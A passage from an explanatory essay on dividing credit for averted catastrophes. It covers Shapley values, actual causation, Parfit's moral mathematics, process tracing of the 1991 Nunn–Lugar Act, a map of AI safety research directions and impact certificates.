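φᵢ is contributor *i*'s share, n is the number of contributors, S is a group that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of people in that group, and v is what a group would achieve by itself. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the people in S come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to S. (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1.) In the example, the funder adds something only to the pair of researcher and organisation. That pair comes before the funder in 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 of the orders, and the funder then adds three points, so the funder's share is 1/3 × 3 = 1.

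The main defence of averaging over orders, which gives the Shapley value, is that no other method satisfies three rules most people would accept. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole result, and anyone who never adds anything to get nothing. Symmetry requires that shares not depend on contributors' names, so two contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. Linearity requires that, if a result is the sum of two separate results, a person's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.

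Linearity is the least intuitive of these rules, but it suits averted catastrophes well. Picture again 100 copies of the world, of which the work rescues six. In three of those six, the researcher and the organisation would have succeeded without the funder, so they divide the credit equally. In the other three, everyone was necessary and each gets a third. Linearity lets an assessor divide the credit world by world and add it up, which gives the researcher

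3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.5.

The funder gets 3 × 1/3 = 1. Someone who somehow learned which kind of world this is would give the funder either a third of the ex post credit or none.

Shapley values can also divide credit when one funder attracts money from others. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, which prompts a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in bed-net spending, the charity's counterfactual impact is $1.2 million and the foundation's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, which is $200,000 more than the two spent. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, so the charity gets some but not all of the credit for the money it attracted.

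### When either team would have been enough

Now suppose two teams each build a safeguard, and manufacturers install both. Either safeguard alone would have cut the risk from 10% to 4%, and the two together cut it no further, so the reduction is overdetermined. If either team had been absent, the risk would still have been 4%, so each team has a counterfactual impact of zero. Yet with neither team, the risk would have been 10%. A funder who judged each team by its counterfactual impact could decide that neither was worth supporting and close both.

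Each team's Shapley value is three points, the average of the six it adds when it comes first and the zero it adds when it comes second. Shared harm can be divided the same way. Sempere imagines that ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and that the first release does all the damage. Removing any one of them would leave the harm unchanged, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm.

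People often discover only in hindsight that an outcome was overdetermined. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* discusses the three Covid-19 vaccines that Western regulators approved in December 2020. Once all three had succeeded, each seemed to matter little. But suppose each team had started with an independent 50% chance of success. Each would then have had a 12.5% chance of producing the only vaccine. These chances add up to 37.5%, far below the 87.5% chance that at least one team would succeed. The Shapley value divides the full 87.5% equally, giving each team about 29%. Adding up contributors' counterfactual claims therefore gives too little total credit when they could have succeeded without one another, and too much when they needed one another.

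### Which safeguard did the work?

Both counterfactual impact and the Shapley value depend only on what different groups would have achieved, not on how the catastrophe was actually prevented. Suppose that the manufacturers installed the first team's safeguard and kept the second team's in a warehouse as a spare. If they would have used the spare had the first safeguard not existed, the numbers are the same as before, and each team still has a Shapley value of three. Yet most people would say that only the first team prevented the catastrophe.

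Philosophers and computer scientists who study "actual causes", the causes of one particular event, have tried to capture this difference. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Under the ordinary legal test, Suzy broke the bottle only if it would have survived but for her throw. It wouldn't have, so by that test she didn't break it.

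Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an approach in which an analyst writes equations for how each event depends on the others, then asks whether the outcome would depend on Suzy's throw under certain conditions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) only lets the analyst hold some facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding actual facts fixed never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Similarly, if the analyst holds fixed that the spare safeguard stayed in its warehouse, the outcome depends on the first team.

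When both safeguards are in use and either would have been enough alone, the cause under Halpern's definition is the two teams together. Each team is part of that cause, but neither is a cause by itself. The earlier definitions he developed with Pearl also let the analyst change other facts. Under those definitions, each team is a cause, because the outcome would have depended on it if the other had done nothing.

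Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the original definition to give each contributor a degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. For each of the two teams, k is 1 because only the other team would have to be absent, so each team's degree is 1/2. In the rock case, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst is allowed to suppose that Billy's well-aimed rock misses.

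Degrees of responsibility are not shares and need not add up to one, although half of six points is three, the same as each team's Shapley value. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, all six supporters have a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. After an 11–0 win, each has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have had to switch first. In the original example, the degrees also depend on how an assessor describes the outcome. The researcher, the organisation and the funder all have a degree of 1 for the risk falling as far as 4%, but the funder has a degree of zero for the risk falling at all, while the other two still have a degree of 1. The measure suits events that either happened or did not, and cannot divide six points among three contributors.

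Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that people should expect to have, given what they know before they act. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have zero, but each has a degree of blame of one tenth. Credit can work the same way. If ten laboratories each guard against a different danger, and nobody can tell which one of the dangers is real, they have equal ex ante credit, but the laboratory guarding against the real danger gets all the ex post credit.

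Halpern takes from other writers a puzzle that is even closer to an averted catastrophe. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Under the older definitions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern's revised definition doesn't count the antidote alone as a cause, but it still counts the antidote and the assassin's change of heart together as one. A safety researcher in one of the 90 worlds that were never in danger is in the bodyguard's position.

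In another version, the assassin adds the poison only because the antidote is already there. The bodyguard now neutralises real poison but has no counterfactual impact, because the coffee would have been harmless without the antidote. A safeguard likewise has no counterfactual impact if people respond by taking exactly as much extra risk as it removes.

### Who counts as a contributor?

The shares that the Shapley value assigns depend heavily on who is listed as a separate contributor. If the funder were really two funders who each paid half, and the last three points needed the money from both, four parties would divide those three points equally. Each funder would get 0.75, so together they would get 1.5, where a single funder got 1. The researcher and the organisation would drop from 2.5 to 2.25 each, although the work and the total funding were the same. Ten equal funders, all of them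 needed, would together get 2.5.

Splitting does not always increase a funder's credit. If either funder's money alone would have been enough, their joint share would be only 0.5, because neither would have been indispensable. A foundation could therefore gain credit by dividing itself into departments that are all indispensable.

Sempere noticed the same effect in a hypothetical vaccination campaign. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at a cost of 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten bodies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each. Nothing about the campaign determines which way of counting is right. The charity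 does better per dollar than the government either way, so the ranking of contributors may stay the same even when counting them differently changes their shares.

Deciding whom to leave out is harder. The safeguard would have done nothing if the manufacturers had refused to install it. Counting them as a single essential contributor lowers the researcher's share from 2.5 to 1.75. Regulators, customers and the researcher's parents may have been necessary too. By Sempere's method, a donor who is one of four necessary parties in saving a life gets a quarter of the credit, and one of a hundred gets a hundredth. Comparing shares across two fields is therefore misleading if one field's assessor listed four parties and the other's listed a hundred.

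Shapley values can give credit to people who did none of the work. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job that produces 100 units of benefit and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is about 8.3, including the two it did not hire. Symmetry requires the applicants' values to be equal because any of them would have added the same amount. The values are a reasonable measure of how scarce the applicants' skills were, but an odd way to credit the applicant who did the work.

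The Shapley value also doesn't account for effort. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. The Shapley value splits the blame equally because both loads were necessary, though many people feel that the first person is more to blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting contributions differently in their own measure, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Some schemes give that job to a jury.

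Even with an agreed list of contributors, an assessor must know what every possible group of them would have achieved. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and only the full group ever existed. The funder's share is 2 of the six points if the researcher and the organisation would have achieved nothing without the funder, and zero if they would have achieved all six anyway. The Shapley value therefore still relies on counterfactuals, and it needs more of them than a simple with-and-without comparison does.

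The number of groups doubles with each new contributor. Twenty people form about a million groups, and the 350 AI safety workers assumed in the microdoom estimates form a 106-digit number of groups, too many for any computer to go through. A machine learning guide that Sempere quotes recommends taking a random sample of the groups, which gives a less precise answer. Sampling makes the calculation feasible, but someone would still have to estimate how safe AI would be if, for example, only 171 particular people had worked in the field.

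### Parfit's miners

So far, this section has used shares only to describe the past. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people go badly wrong when they use shares to decide what to do. The first mistake in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) is to think that the good a person does equals their share of what the group achieves.

Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can work the lift that would save them. Five people are available, one of whom could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform and the credit is divided equally, each is credited with saving twenty lives. A fifth rescuer who goes by these shares will join the others rather than save the ten, who then die needlessly because four rescuers were enough to save the miners.

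When everyone is necessary, equal shares instead understate each person's contribution. In Parfit's second case, all four possible rescuers are needed to save 100 miners, but one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. If that rescuer counts only a one-quarter share of the rescue, or 25 lives, they will leave to save the 50, and the 100 miners will die.

Parfit tries correcting each person's share for their effect on the others' shares. In the first case, the fifth rescuer reduces the shares of the other four from 25 lives to 20. That total loss of 20 cancels the fifth rescuer's own share. In the second, the fourth rescuer raises the other three shares from zero to 25, and so can claim 25 + 75 = 100 lives. Each corrected share is just the difference that person makes to the number of lives saved. Parfit concludes that people should simply choose the act that leads to the most lives being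 saved.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that Parfit was attacking a cruder method. The calculation can include what the fifth rescuer could do elsewhere, by crediting ten lives to any group that includes this person but is too small to work the lift. The fifth rescuer's Shapley value is then 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying. In the second case, the rescuer who could save 50 others gets 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving. The right choice gets the larger share in both cases, although 28 is an odd amount of credit for someone who saves ten people. It includes credit for having been able to help with the lift. But leaving gets the larger share in the first case only because it saves 110 people in total, while staying saves 100. A rescuer who knows enough to calculate the shares already knows these totals and can compare them directly.

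Parfit's own rule has trouble with overdetermination. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, neither person made a difference, so by that rule neither did harm. He therefore added that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, and that the same applies to benefits. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection by the philosopher Eggleston that this makes mere participation matter morally, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. Parfit does limit the addition by saying that people who believe a group is already large enough have no moral reason to join it. On this view, two teams that unknowingly duplicated each other's safeguard did good together, but a third team that knew about both should work on something else.

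### Two donors, three projects

Sempere argues that counterfactual impact is a worse guide than Shapley values. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. One large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while two small projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, because it would have failed without either of them. If they fund one small project each, each can claim only 10. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore choose the large project, even though the small ones would produce 20 units in total. Shapley values would lead them to the small projects, because each donor would be credited with 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for a small one.

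This is a good reason not to choose projects by how much credit a donor could claim for them, but a weaker reason to give up counterfactual reasoning, which means estimating what a gift will change given what the other donor is likely to do. A donor who expects the other to fund a small project will add 10 units by funding the other small one, and nothing by paying for half of the large one. The bad outcome happens only if each expects the other to choose the large project. Parfit concludes that in coordination problems like this, each person may act rightly, given what the other does, while the two together act wrongly. The donors can avoid the bad outcome by talking to each other first.

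If one donor has already given $1,000 to the large project, the Shapley value becomes the worse guide. The second donor can bring the total to 15 units by joining in, or to 10 by funding a small project, but the donor's Shapley values for these choices are still 7.5 and 10, which favor the small project. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still "live". *Cooperative or competitive altruism* agreed, but argued that large funders can rarely treat other people's decisions as settled, because those people will react in later years. However, a funder can include these reactions in its estimate of what its own grant will change.

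Shapley values can also encourage too many people to do the same thing. A commenter on the same post returned to the three vaccine teams, each with a 50% chance of success, and supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected benefit, after costs, is

- one team: 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2
- two teams: 0.75 × 8 − 4 = 2
- three teams: 0.875 × 8 − 6 = 1

The third attempt wastes a unit. But all three teams go ahead, because each then has a Shapley value of one third of a unit and would get nothing for staying out. The post's author had called the Shapley value indisputably correct for cooperation, but eventually accepted that it was the wrong tool. The author still objected that telling people to improve their estimates of their counterfactual impact gives them no method for cooperating with others whose plans they do not know.

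### When past results are a bad guide

Funders who ignore shares of credit usually ask what their next dollar will achieve. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the usual way of answering this is also unreliable. Charity evaluators look at what a programme has achieved per dollar so far and assume the next dollar will do about as well, which Côté and Steuwer call myopic marginalism. This works for bed nets, because each extra net does roughly as much good as the last one, but it fails for what they call lumpy benefits, which arrive all at once after enough people have contributed.

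Their simplest example is a rock that two farmers can move together but neither can move alone. An employer who saw that the first worker moved nothing, and expected the same of the second, would never hire anyone. Their historical example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Anyone who measured the results of campaigning shortly before that point would have seen very little.

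Preventive work can also have no effect until enough of it is done. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the risk by six percentage points, but only if all ten manufacturers install it. An evaluator who relied on past results would recommend giving up after the ninth installation, because the first nine had achieved nothing, even though the tenth would bring the full reduction.

The Shapley value would credit each manufacturer with 0.6 points. Côté and Steuwer agree that it is the right solution in principle, but an evaluator can't calculate it without knowing where the threshold is, and usually nobody knows. China was the only country that practised footbinding, so reformers there could not learn from an earlier case how large a minority they needed. There is also no earlier case to learn from when a catastrophe has never happened. Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators should accept vaguer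 comparisons, and that a donor may reasonably choose either a charity with proven results or one attempting a larger, less measurable change.

They are right about past results, but a donor deciding what to do needs only a rough probability that the donation will decide the outcome. Parfit makes this point about voting, using an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the result affects 200 million Americans, the vote is worth casting when the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote.

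The same reasoning applies to the ten manufacturers if an evaluator knows only that the safeguard needs between one and ten of them to install it, with each number equally likely. The first installation has a one in ten chance of achieving the six points. If it achieves nothing, the second has a one in nine chance, and after nine failures the tenth is certain to succeed. Each failure improves the next installation's chances, which is the opposite of what past returns would suggest. But repeated failures might also mean that the safeguard doesn't work at all, and an evaluator would have to guess how likely that is. Where such guesses are very poor, the vague comparisons that Côté and Steuwer recommend may be the best anyone can do.

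### Dividing a reward and choosing an action

The Shapley value is itself an average of counterfactual impacts, the average amount a contributor would add by joining at a random point if nobody else joined afterwards. It is a sensible guide for someone who has no idea who else has joined or will join, but most people deciding what to do know more than that.

Suppose the researcher and the organisation in the original example will go ahead with or without the funder, who could spend the same money on an unrelated project that would remove two points of risk by itself. The funder's share of the joint work is only one point, so a funder who went by shares would choose the other project, and the total reduction would be 3 + 2 = 5 points. But the funder's counterfactual impact in the joint work is three points, which is more than two, so choosing by counterfactual impact would keep the funder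 in the joint work and bring the total to six.

The shares are more useful to a prize committee that has $6 million to award after the work is finished. Its decision can't change how far the risk fell, and it needs amounts that add up to $6 million. Dividing the prize by Shapley value gives the researcher and the organisation $2.5 million each and the funder $1 million.

Courts that award damages have a different aim and divide the total differently. Chockler and Halpern describe two people who throw rocks and together destroy a $100 bottle, though either rock would have been enough. Each has a degree of responsibility of one half, but under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other has no money. The doctrine protects the person who suffered the loss, but when a catastrophe is averted, nobody has a loss to recover.

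A reward for past work also affects future choices once people expect it. Suppose the committee would pay $3 million to each of two teams that built safeguards when one would have been enough. A team that saw another finish could then build a second safeguard just to collect the money. Paying only for counterfactual impact would remove that incentive, but it would leave two teams with nothing if they had started at the same time, each with good reason to fear that the other would fail. The committee could pay the teams that started together and refuse the latecomer, but only if it could find out what each team knew when it began.

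## How do historians and evaluators trace a contribution?

Historians use documents and witnesses to work out what people knew and when. Before anyone can divide the credit for preventing a catastrophe, someone has to use such evidence to show that each contributor affected the outcome. One well-documented case is the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, through which the US Congress paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Two private foundations had funded research on nuclear dangers for years, and the Senate passed the law within about a week of a briefing on that research.

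### From a grant to a law

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 1989. The two foundations funded scholars at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford who wanted the superpowers to work together on securing and reducing their weapons. In November 1991 a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter published *Soviet Nuclear Fission* with Carnegie's support. The report explained how weapons, nuclear material or expertise could fall into dangerous hands if the Soviet Union broke up.

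Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, already had the same worry. He had met the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Moscow after a failed coup that August, and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. He and Congressman Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion on humanitarian aid and help with dismantling weapons. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on 13 November because the White House gave them little support and opponents saw it as foreign aid.

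Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter presented the report's findings, then stayed with three Senate aides to draft a new bill. On 21 November he repeated the briefing over breakfast for 16 senators. The Senate soon passed the bill by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The final version provided $400 million.

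### Would Congress have acted anyway?

The historian Benjamin Soskis reviewed the published evidence in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy to help it learn what earlier philanthropists had achieved. He concluded that Nunn might have got a similar law passed without the Harvard report, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". The Soviet Union was about to break up, so a delay might have left some nuclear material unsecured. On this view, the foundations deserve credit mainly for helping the law pass sooner.

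Soskis was less sure about other causal links. He had not established how much of the report ended up in the law, or whether the scholars could have done the research with their universities' money. He also could not say how to divide the credit among Carnegie, MacArthur and a third foundation, W. Alton Jones.

The main argument for the report's influence is that Nunn's first plan failed, but a similar one succeeded within two weeks, once senators had heard Carter. In some of the accounts that Soskis read, the failed plan serves much like an experimental control, but it is a poor one because so much else changed in the meantime. The price fell from $1 billion to $700 million, Nunn gained a Republican partner, and the sponsors now presented the weapons money as defence spending.

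Andrew Newman's thesis *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2001) adds intelligence briefings and warnings from Soviet visitors. One visitor, the atomic energy official Viktor Mikhailov, told senators that his country had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", but lacked the money and facilities to do it. Newman found it unclear how much the Harvard study had influenced Congress, though he thought it had probably strengthened its supporters' resolve and won over some of the undecided.

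Dates help sort out these rival explanations. If Mikhailov spoke around 24 October, according to one account, some senators heard his warning before the first plan failed, so the warning alone can hardly explain the change. Newman places the Soviet briefings just after the failure, which would make them a much stronger rival to Carter's.

Another vote suggests that the report wasn't the only cause. The Senate adopted the food and medicine part of the package by 87 to 7. If an analysis of nuclear weapons had been the main reason senators changed their minds, food aid should have received less support than the weapons money. But the two votes were not independent, because the senators at Carter's breakfast had agreed to propose both measures together.

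### The word of those who took part

Public records document the grants, the report, the withdrawal of the first plan and the final vote, but the evidence that Carter's briefing changed senators' minds comes almost entirely from people who helped create the programme. Nunn and Lugar wrote that their colleagues set aside objections to Soviet aid after learning of Carter's analysis, and that they had never seen the Senate change its opinion so abruptly. Carter told a similar story in a 1999 book with William Perry of Stanford, who had also been at the first meeting. Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, gave a similar account.

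Soskis writes that several senators changed their votes, but voting records can't confirm this. To avoid a filibuster, Nunn and Aspin had withdrawn their plan, so there seems to be no earlier vote to compare. Aspin did mention the report's good effect at a hearing in December 1991. That remark is free of the errors of later memory, though Aspin was hardly neutral.

The accounts also differ. Carter and Perry put the Senate vote on 28 November, while a later case study puts it on 25 November. The 28th was Thanksgiving Day, so Carter and Perry probably misremembered. More seriously, Lugar suggested in a 1999 article that warnings from Russian leaders, not the American experts, had brought about the law. Carter and Perry recalled that the senators and their aides had been working on a similar scheme before the briefing. This part of their account deserves more trust than the rest because it reduces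 their own credit.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Political scientists use process tracing to weigh evidence of this kind. To test a claim about causes in a single case, such as the claim that the Harvard report helped to pass the law, they ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Depending on the answers, each piece of evidence provides one of four standard tests of the claim.

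A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Here, the report's findings had to reach senators before the vote. If Carter had finished the work in January 1992, after the vote, the claim would be false. Passing the test proves little, since senators had seen many other reports by then.

In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a senator's diary entry for 21 November about switching sides because of Carter. Finding such an entry would nearly settle the matter, but not finding one would mean little, because few senators keep such diaries.

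Most evidence, such as general praise for the report, is a "straw in the wind", only slightly more likely to exist if the claim is true. Historians seldom find evidence for a "doubly decisive" test, which can settle the question either way. Suppose that a party official had privately recorded every senator's intentions the day before the breakfast and the day after. If only those who heard Carter had changed their minds, the claim would be close to certain, and if none of them had, it would be almost certainly false.

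The same evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. Carter's presence while the aides drafted the bill is close to a smoking gun for the claim that he helped write it. It is only a straw in the wind for the claim that the law depended on him, since the aides already had a scheme of their own.

### Putting numbers on a witness

These labels don't specify how much an evaluator should change their mind. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, addressed this with Contribution Tracing, which adds Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evaluator first states exactly what a programme is supposed to have contributed and how probable that seems. They then list the evidence worth looking for and estimate how likely each item is to turn up if the claim is true and if it is false.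 They collect the evidence and update the probability only after making these estimates, which makes it harder to interpret every finding as support for the answer they hoped for.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce applied the method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In a report for EBA (2021), a Swedish committee that evaluates foreign aid, Befani recalls that the method grew out of an earlier use of process tracing at the charity Oxfam.

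Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the Harvard report won votes the bill needed, then reads an aide's recollection that it did. The evaluator judges that the aide would be six times as likely to say this if it were true. The probability rises to

(0.3 × 6) / (0.3 × 6 + 0.7) = 0.72, or 72%.

Now the evaluator finds the same story in another book and multiplies by six again:

(0.3 × 6 × 6) / (0.3 × 6 × 6 + 0.7) = 0.94, or 94%.

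This would be correct if the second book reported an independent witness. If its author took the story from the first book, the probability stays at 72%. Many cases fall in between. If the second witness had often talked over the events with the first, the new account might be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, which would raise the probability to 79%.

With the Nunn–Lugar Act, it is easy to count the same few people several times by treating each source as a separate witness. For the meeting, the drafting and the breakfast, Newman cites Carter and Perry's book, and a National Defense University case study quotes Nunn and Lugar's own essay.

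Bayes' rule also shows how the four tests are related. The figures below are invented, and the evaluator starts from 30% each time.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
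| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

All of these inputs are judgements, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. The aide's testimony, which raises a probability of 30% to 72%, would raise one of 10% only to 40% and one of 50% to 86%. Contribution Tracing can't remove disagreements about the inputs, but it shows two evaluators exactly where they differ.

### Interested witnesses and famous successes

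Testimony is weaker evidence when the witness would probably have said the same thing even if it were false. The MacArthur Foundation states that evidence from studies it supported helped win the votes for the Nunn–Lugar Act. If a foundation is 95% likely to make such a claim when it is true and 80% likely when it is false, the statement should raise a reader's estimate that the claim is true from 30% to only 34%. Critics can have an interest too, as with the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, which wrote that the programme had done relatively little and had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy.

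An admission against the witness's own interest deserves more weight. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010) published the doubts of Elena Sokova, a Russian-born expert who could hardly imagine Soviet weapons scientists selling their secrets to hostile states. If she is right, the baseline risk was lower than the foundations' admirers suppose, and the foundations may have averted less even if they were essential to the law.

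Even neutral historians tend to find more of whatever they set out to study. Newman, whose subject was Congress, called the programme "a creature of Congress". The Commonwealth Club, a public forum in California, attributes the approach to a Harvard–Stanford team funded mainly by Carnegie. These accounts are compatible, since scholars can supply an idea and legislators can turn it into law, but they differ on who deserves the most credit.

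The choice of cases distorts the picture further. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) says it commissioned historians to analyse "major philanthropic success stories". Suppose foundations make 40 grants of $5 million each to change a policy, and two succeed. Someone who studies only those two will conclude that a policy change costs $5 million, but the foundations spent $100 million per success. Studying only successes also makes it hard to see what worked. Hamburg's talent for bringing people together looks decisive in this story, but other foundation presidents may have held equally good meetings that led to nothing.

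Karnofsky acknowledged in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* that the largest and most prominent claims of impact were generally the hardest to assess. The experts he asked knew of no study that looked systematically across many attempts to change policy.

The Pugwash conferences, another famous success, began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957 to discuss disarmament. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, found a fairly strong case that they had influenced the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles. People closely involved in the negotiations had credited the conferences directly. The American branch wanted only $50,000 for 1963 and ran on about half that in most years. If either treaty depended on the conferences, few grants have achieved as much for the money. But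 Karnofsky relied on a literature review rather than a detailed case study, and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is an obvious rival explanation for the test ban.

Missing records can also shift credit. According to the Wilson Center, the evidence that foundations influence policy is often fragmentary. Soskis found far more about Carnegie's part than about MacArthur's, and very little about W. Alton Jones's. He could not find several internal MacArthur reports that another author had cited. Carnegie may have done the most or only published the most. Some of the politics went unrecorded because Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining at the breakfast, where some senators wanted favours in return for their support.

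### From "contributed" to "how much"

Even perfect process tracing doesn't show how large a contribution was. Befani and Mayne explain in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that their procedure is meant to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, and does not measure the impact itself. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* likewise warns that the method "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention". A 72% probability that the Harvard report won votes doesn't give its authors 72% of the credit, because the report may have won two votes or twenty.

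The final margin is only a rough guide to the briefing's effect. The bill would have passed by 70 to 24 even if all 16 senators at the breakfast would otherwise have voted against it, but many members of Congress follow senior colleagues, and several powerful senators supported the bill. Congress was about to go home for the year, so a few determined opponents could have stopped the bill by delaying it. The briefing may have mattered most by getting the bill to a vote in time.

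If Congress would have passed the same law six months later without the report, the extra speed may have made little difference, because the programme was slow to start anyway. Newman records that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not qualify for the money until April 1992, and American officials then had to negotiate agreements with each country. Of the $800 million authorised for the first two years, $330 million expired before the Pentagon could spend it.

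A six-month delay in the law would have delayed the work by six months if every later step had taken just as long. But most of that work came well after the chaotic winter of 1991–92, the period that makes speed seem so valuable. A full estimate would require knowing how dangerous the later months were, which process tracing cannot measure.

By Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by the end of 2009. That count overstates the programme's contribution, because some of those weapons would have been eliminated without it. Gorbachev had announced large cuts before the law passed, and in the first five years Russia refused American help with dismantling warheads. The count is also little help in judging whether the programme prevented theft, the danger that had most worried Carter, because a warehouse that nobody broke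 into may have been secure or just lucky.

### A map of AI safety research

A field such as AI safety has many more contributions to trace than a single law does. In July 2026 a writer on an online forum tried to map how the field's research directions arose, using a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Each entry listed an event, such as a founding, grant or publication, with its date, a source, the person or organisation responsible, and one of 18 research directions. The writer also counted research papers on each topic by searching for keywords.

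The map helps establish the order of events, which a hoop test requires. An organisation founded in 2022 can't have started a line of research that was already producing papers in 2020. The map can also reveal contributions that people have stopped noticing. Its last separate event for reward modelling, the part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that predicts preferences, dates from 2017, yet papers on RLHF as a whole rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The work had become so ordinary that people no longer thought of it as safety research.

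That sequence doesn't show that the early safety papers caused the later boom. Companies might have developed the method anyway, and a map of what happened can't show what would have happened otherwise. The contributor acknowledges that the explanations for each shift are interpretations. An arrow from one group to another usually means only that the first group worked on the same topic earlier. To show influence, a historian would need drafts, emails or interviews, but AI companies keep most internal records confidential. Collecting testimony soon would help, since witnesses to Arkhipov's role on B-59 still contradicted one another decades later.

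The map's numbers also depend on what its maker collected. Philosophy and strategy seem to shrink from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the first figure is six events out of nine, and the search covered recent years far more thoroughly. Research into models' inner workings produced about 37 times as many papers as its $1 million or so in recorded grants would predict. The grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers, so this gap could equally mean that funders neglected the field or that companies paid for much of the work themselves.

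The table alone is also not enough to trace a particular grant to a particular result, as Soskis tried to do, because it classifies grants by research direction and mentions recipients only in free-text notes. Tracing even one direction properly would take a lot of work, so people who want to score hundreds of projects at once need a quicker method.

The table could still help historians choose their cases. It includes directions that faded, such as the mathematical study of idealised agents, so they could pick several entries at random and trace them all instead of starting with a famous success. The table would still omit projects that failed before they published anything or won a grant.

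## What happens when people are paid for past impact?

A historian may take months to trace one contribution, and usually reaches a conclusion too late to affect anyone's plans. Retroactive funding pays people based on such conclusions, after the results of their work are known. If people trust a funder to reward good work later, they have a reason to start it now.

Founders still need money before they are paid for their impact, and they can raise it by selling impact certificates before the work begins. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit, or to future payment, for a piece of work.

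### From founder to investor to buyer

In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), gives an invented example. A founder needs $1 million to rid Senegal of malaria, and charitable foundations turn the founder down. Investors pay the $1 million and receive certificates for the whole project. The plan works, and the people of Senegal gain benefits worth $5 million. A foundation then buys the certificates for $5 million, so the investors make $4 million. If the plan had failed, nobody would have bought the certificates and the investors would have lost their $1 million.

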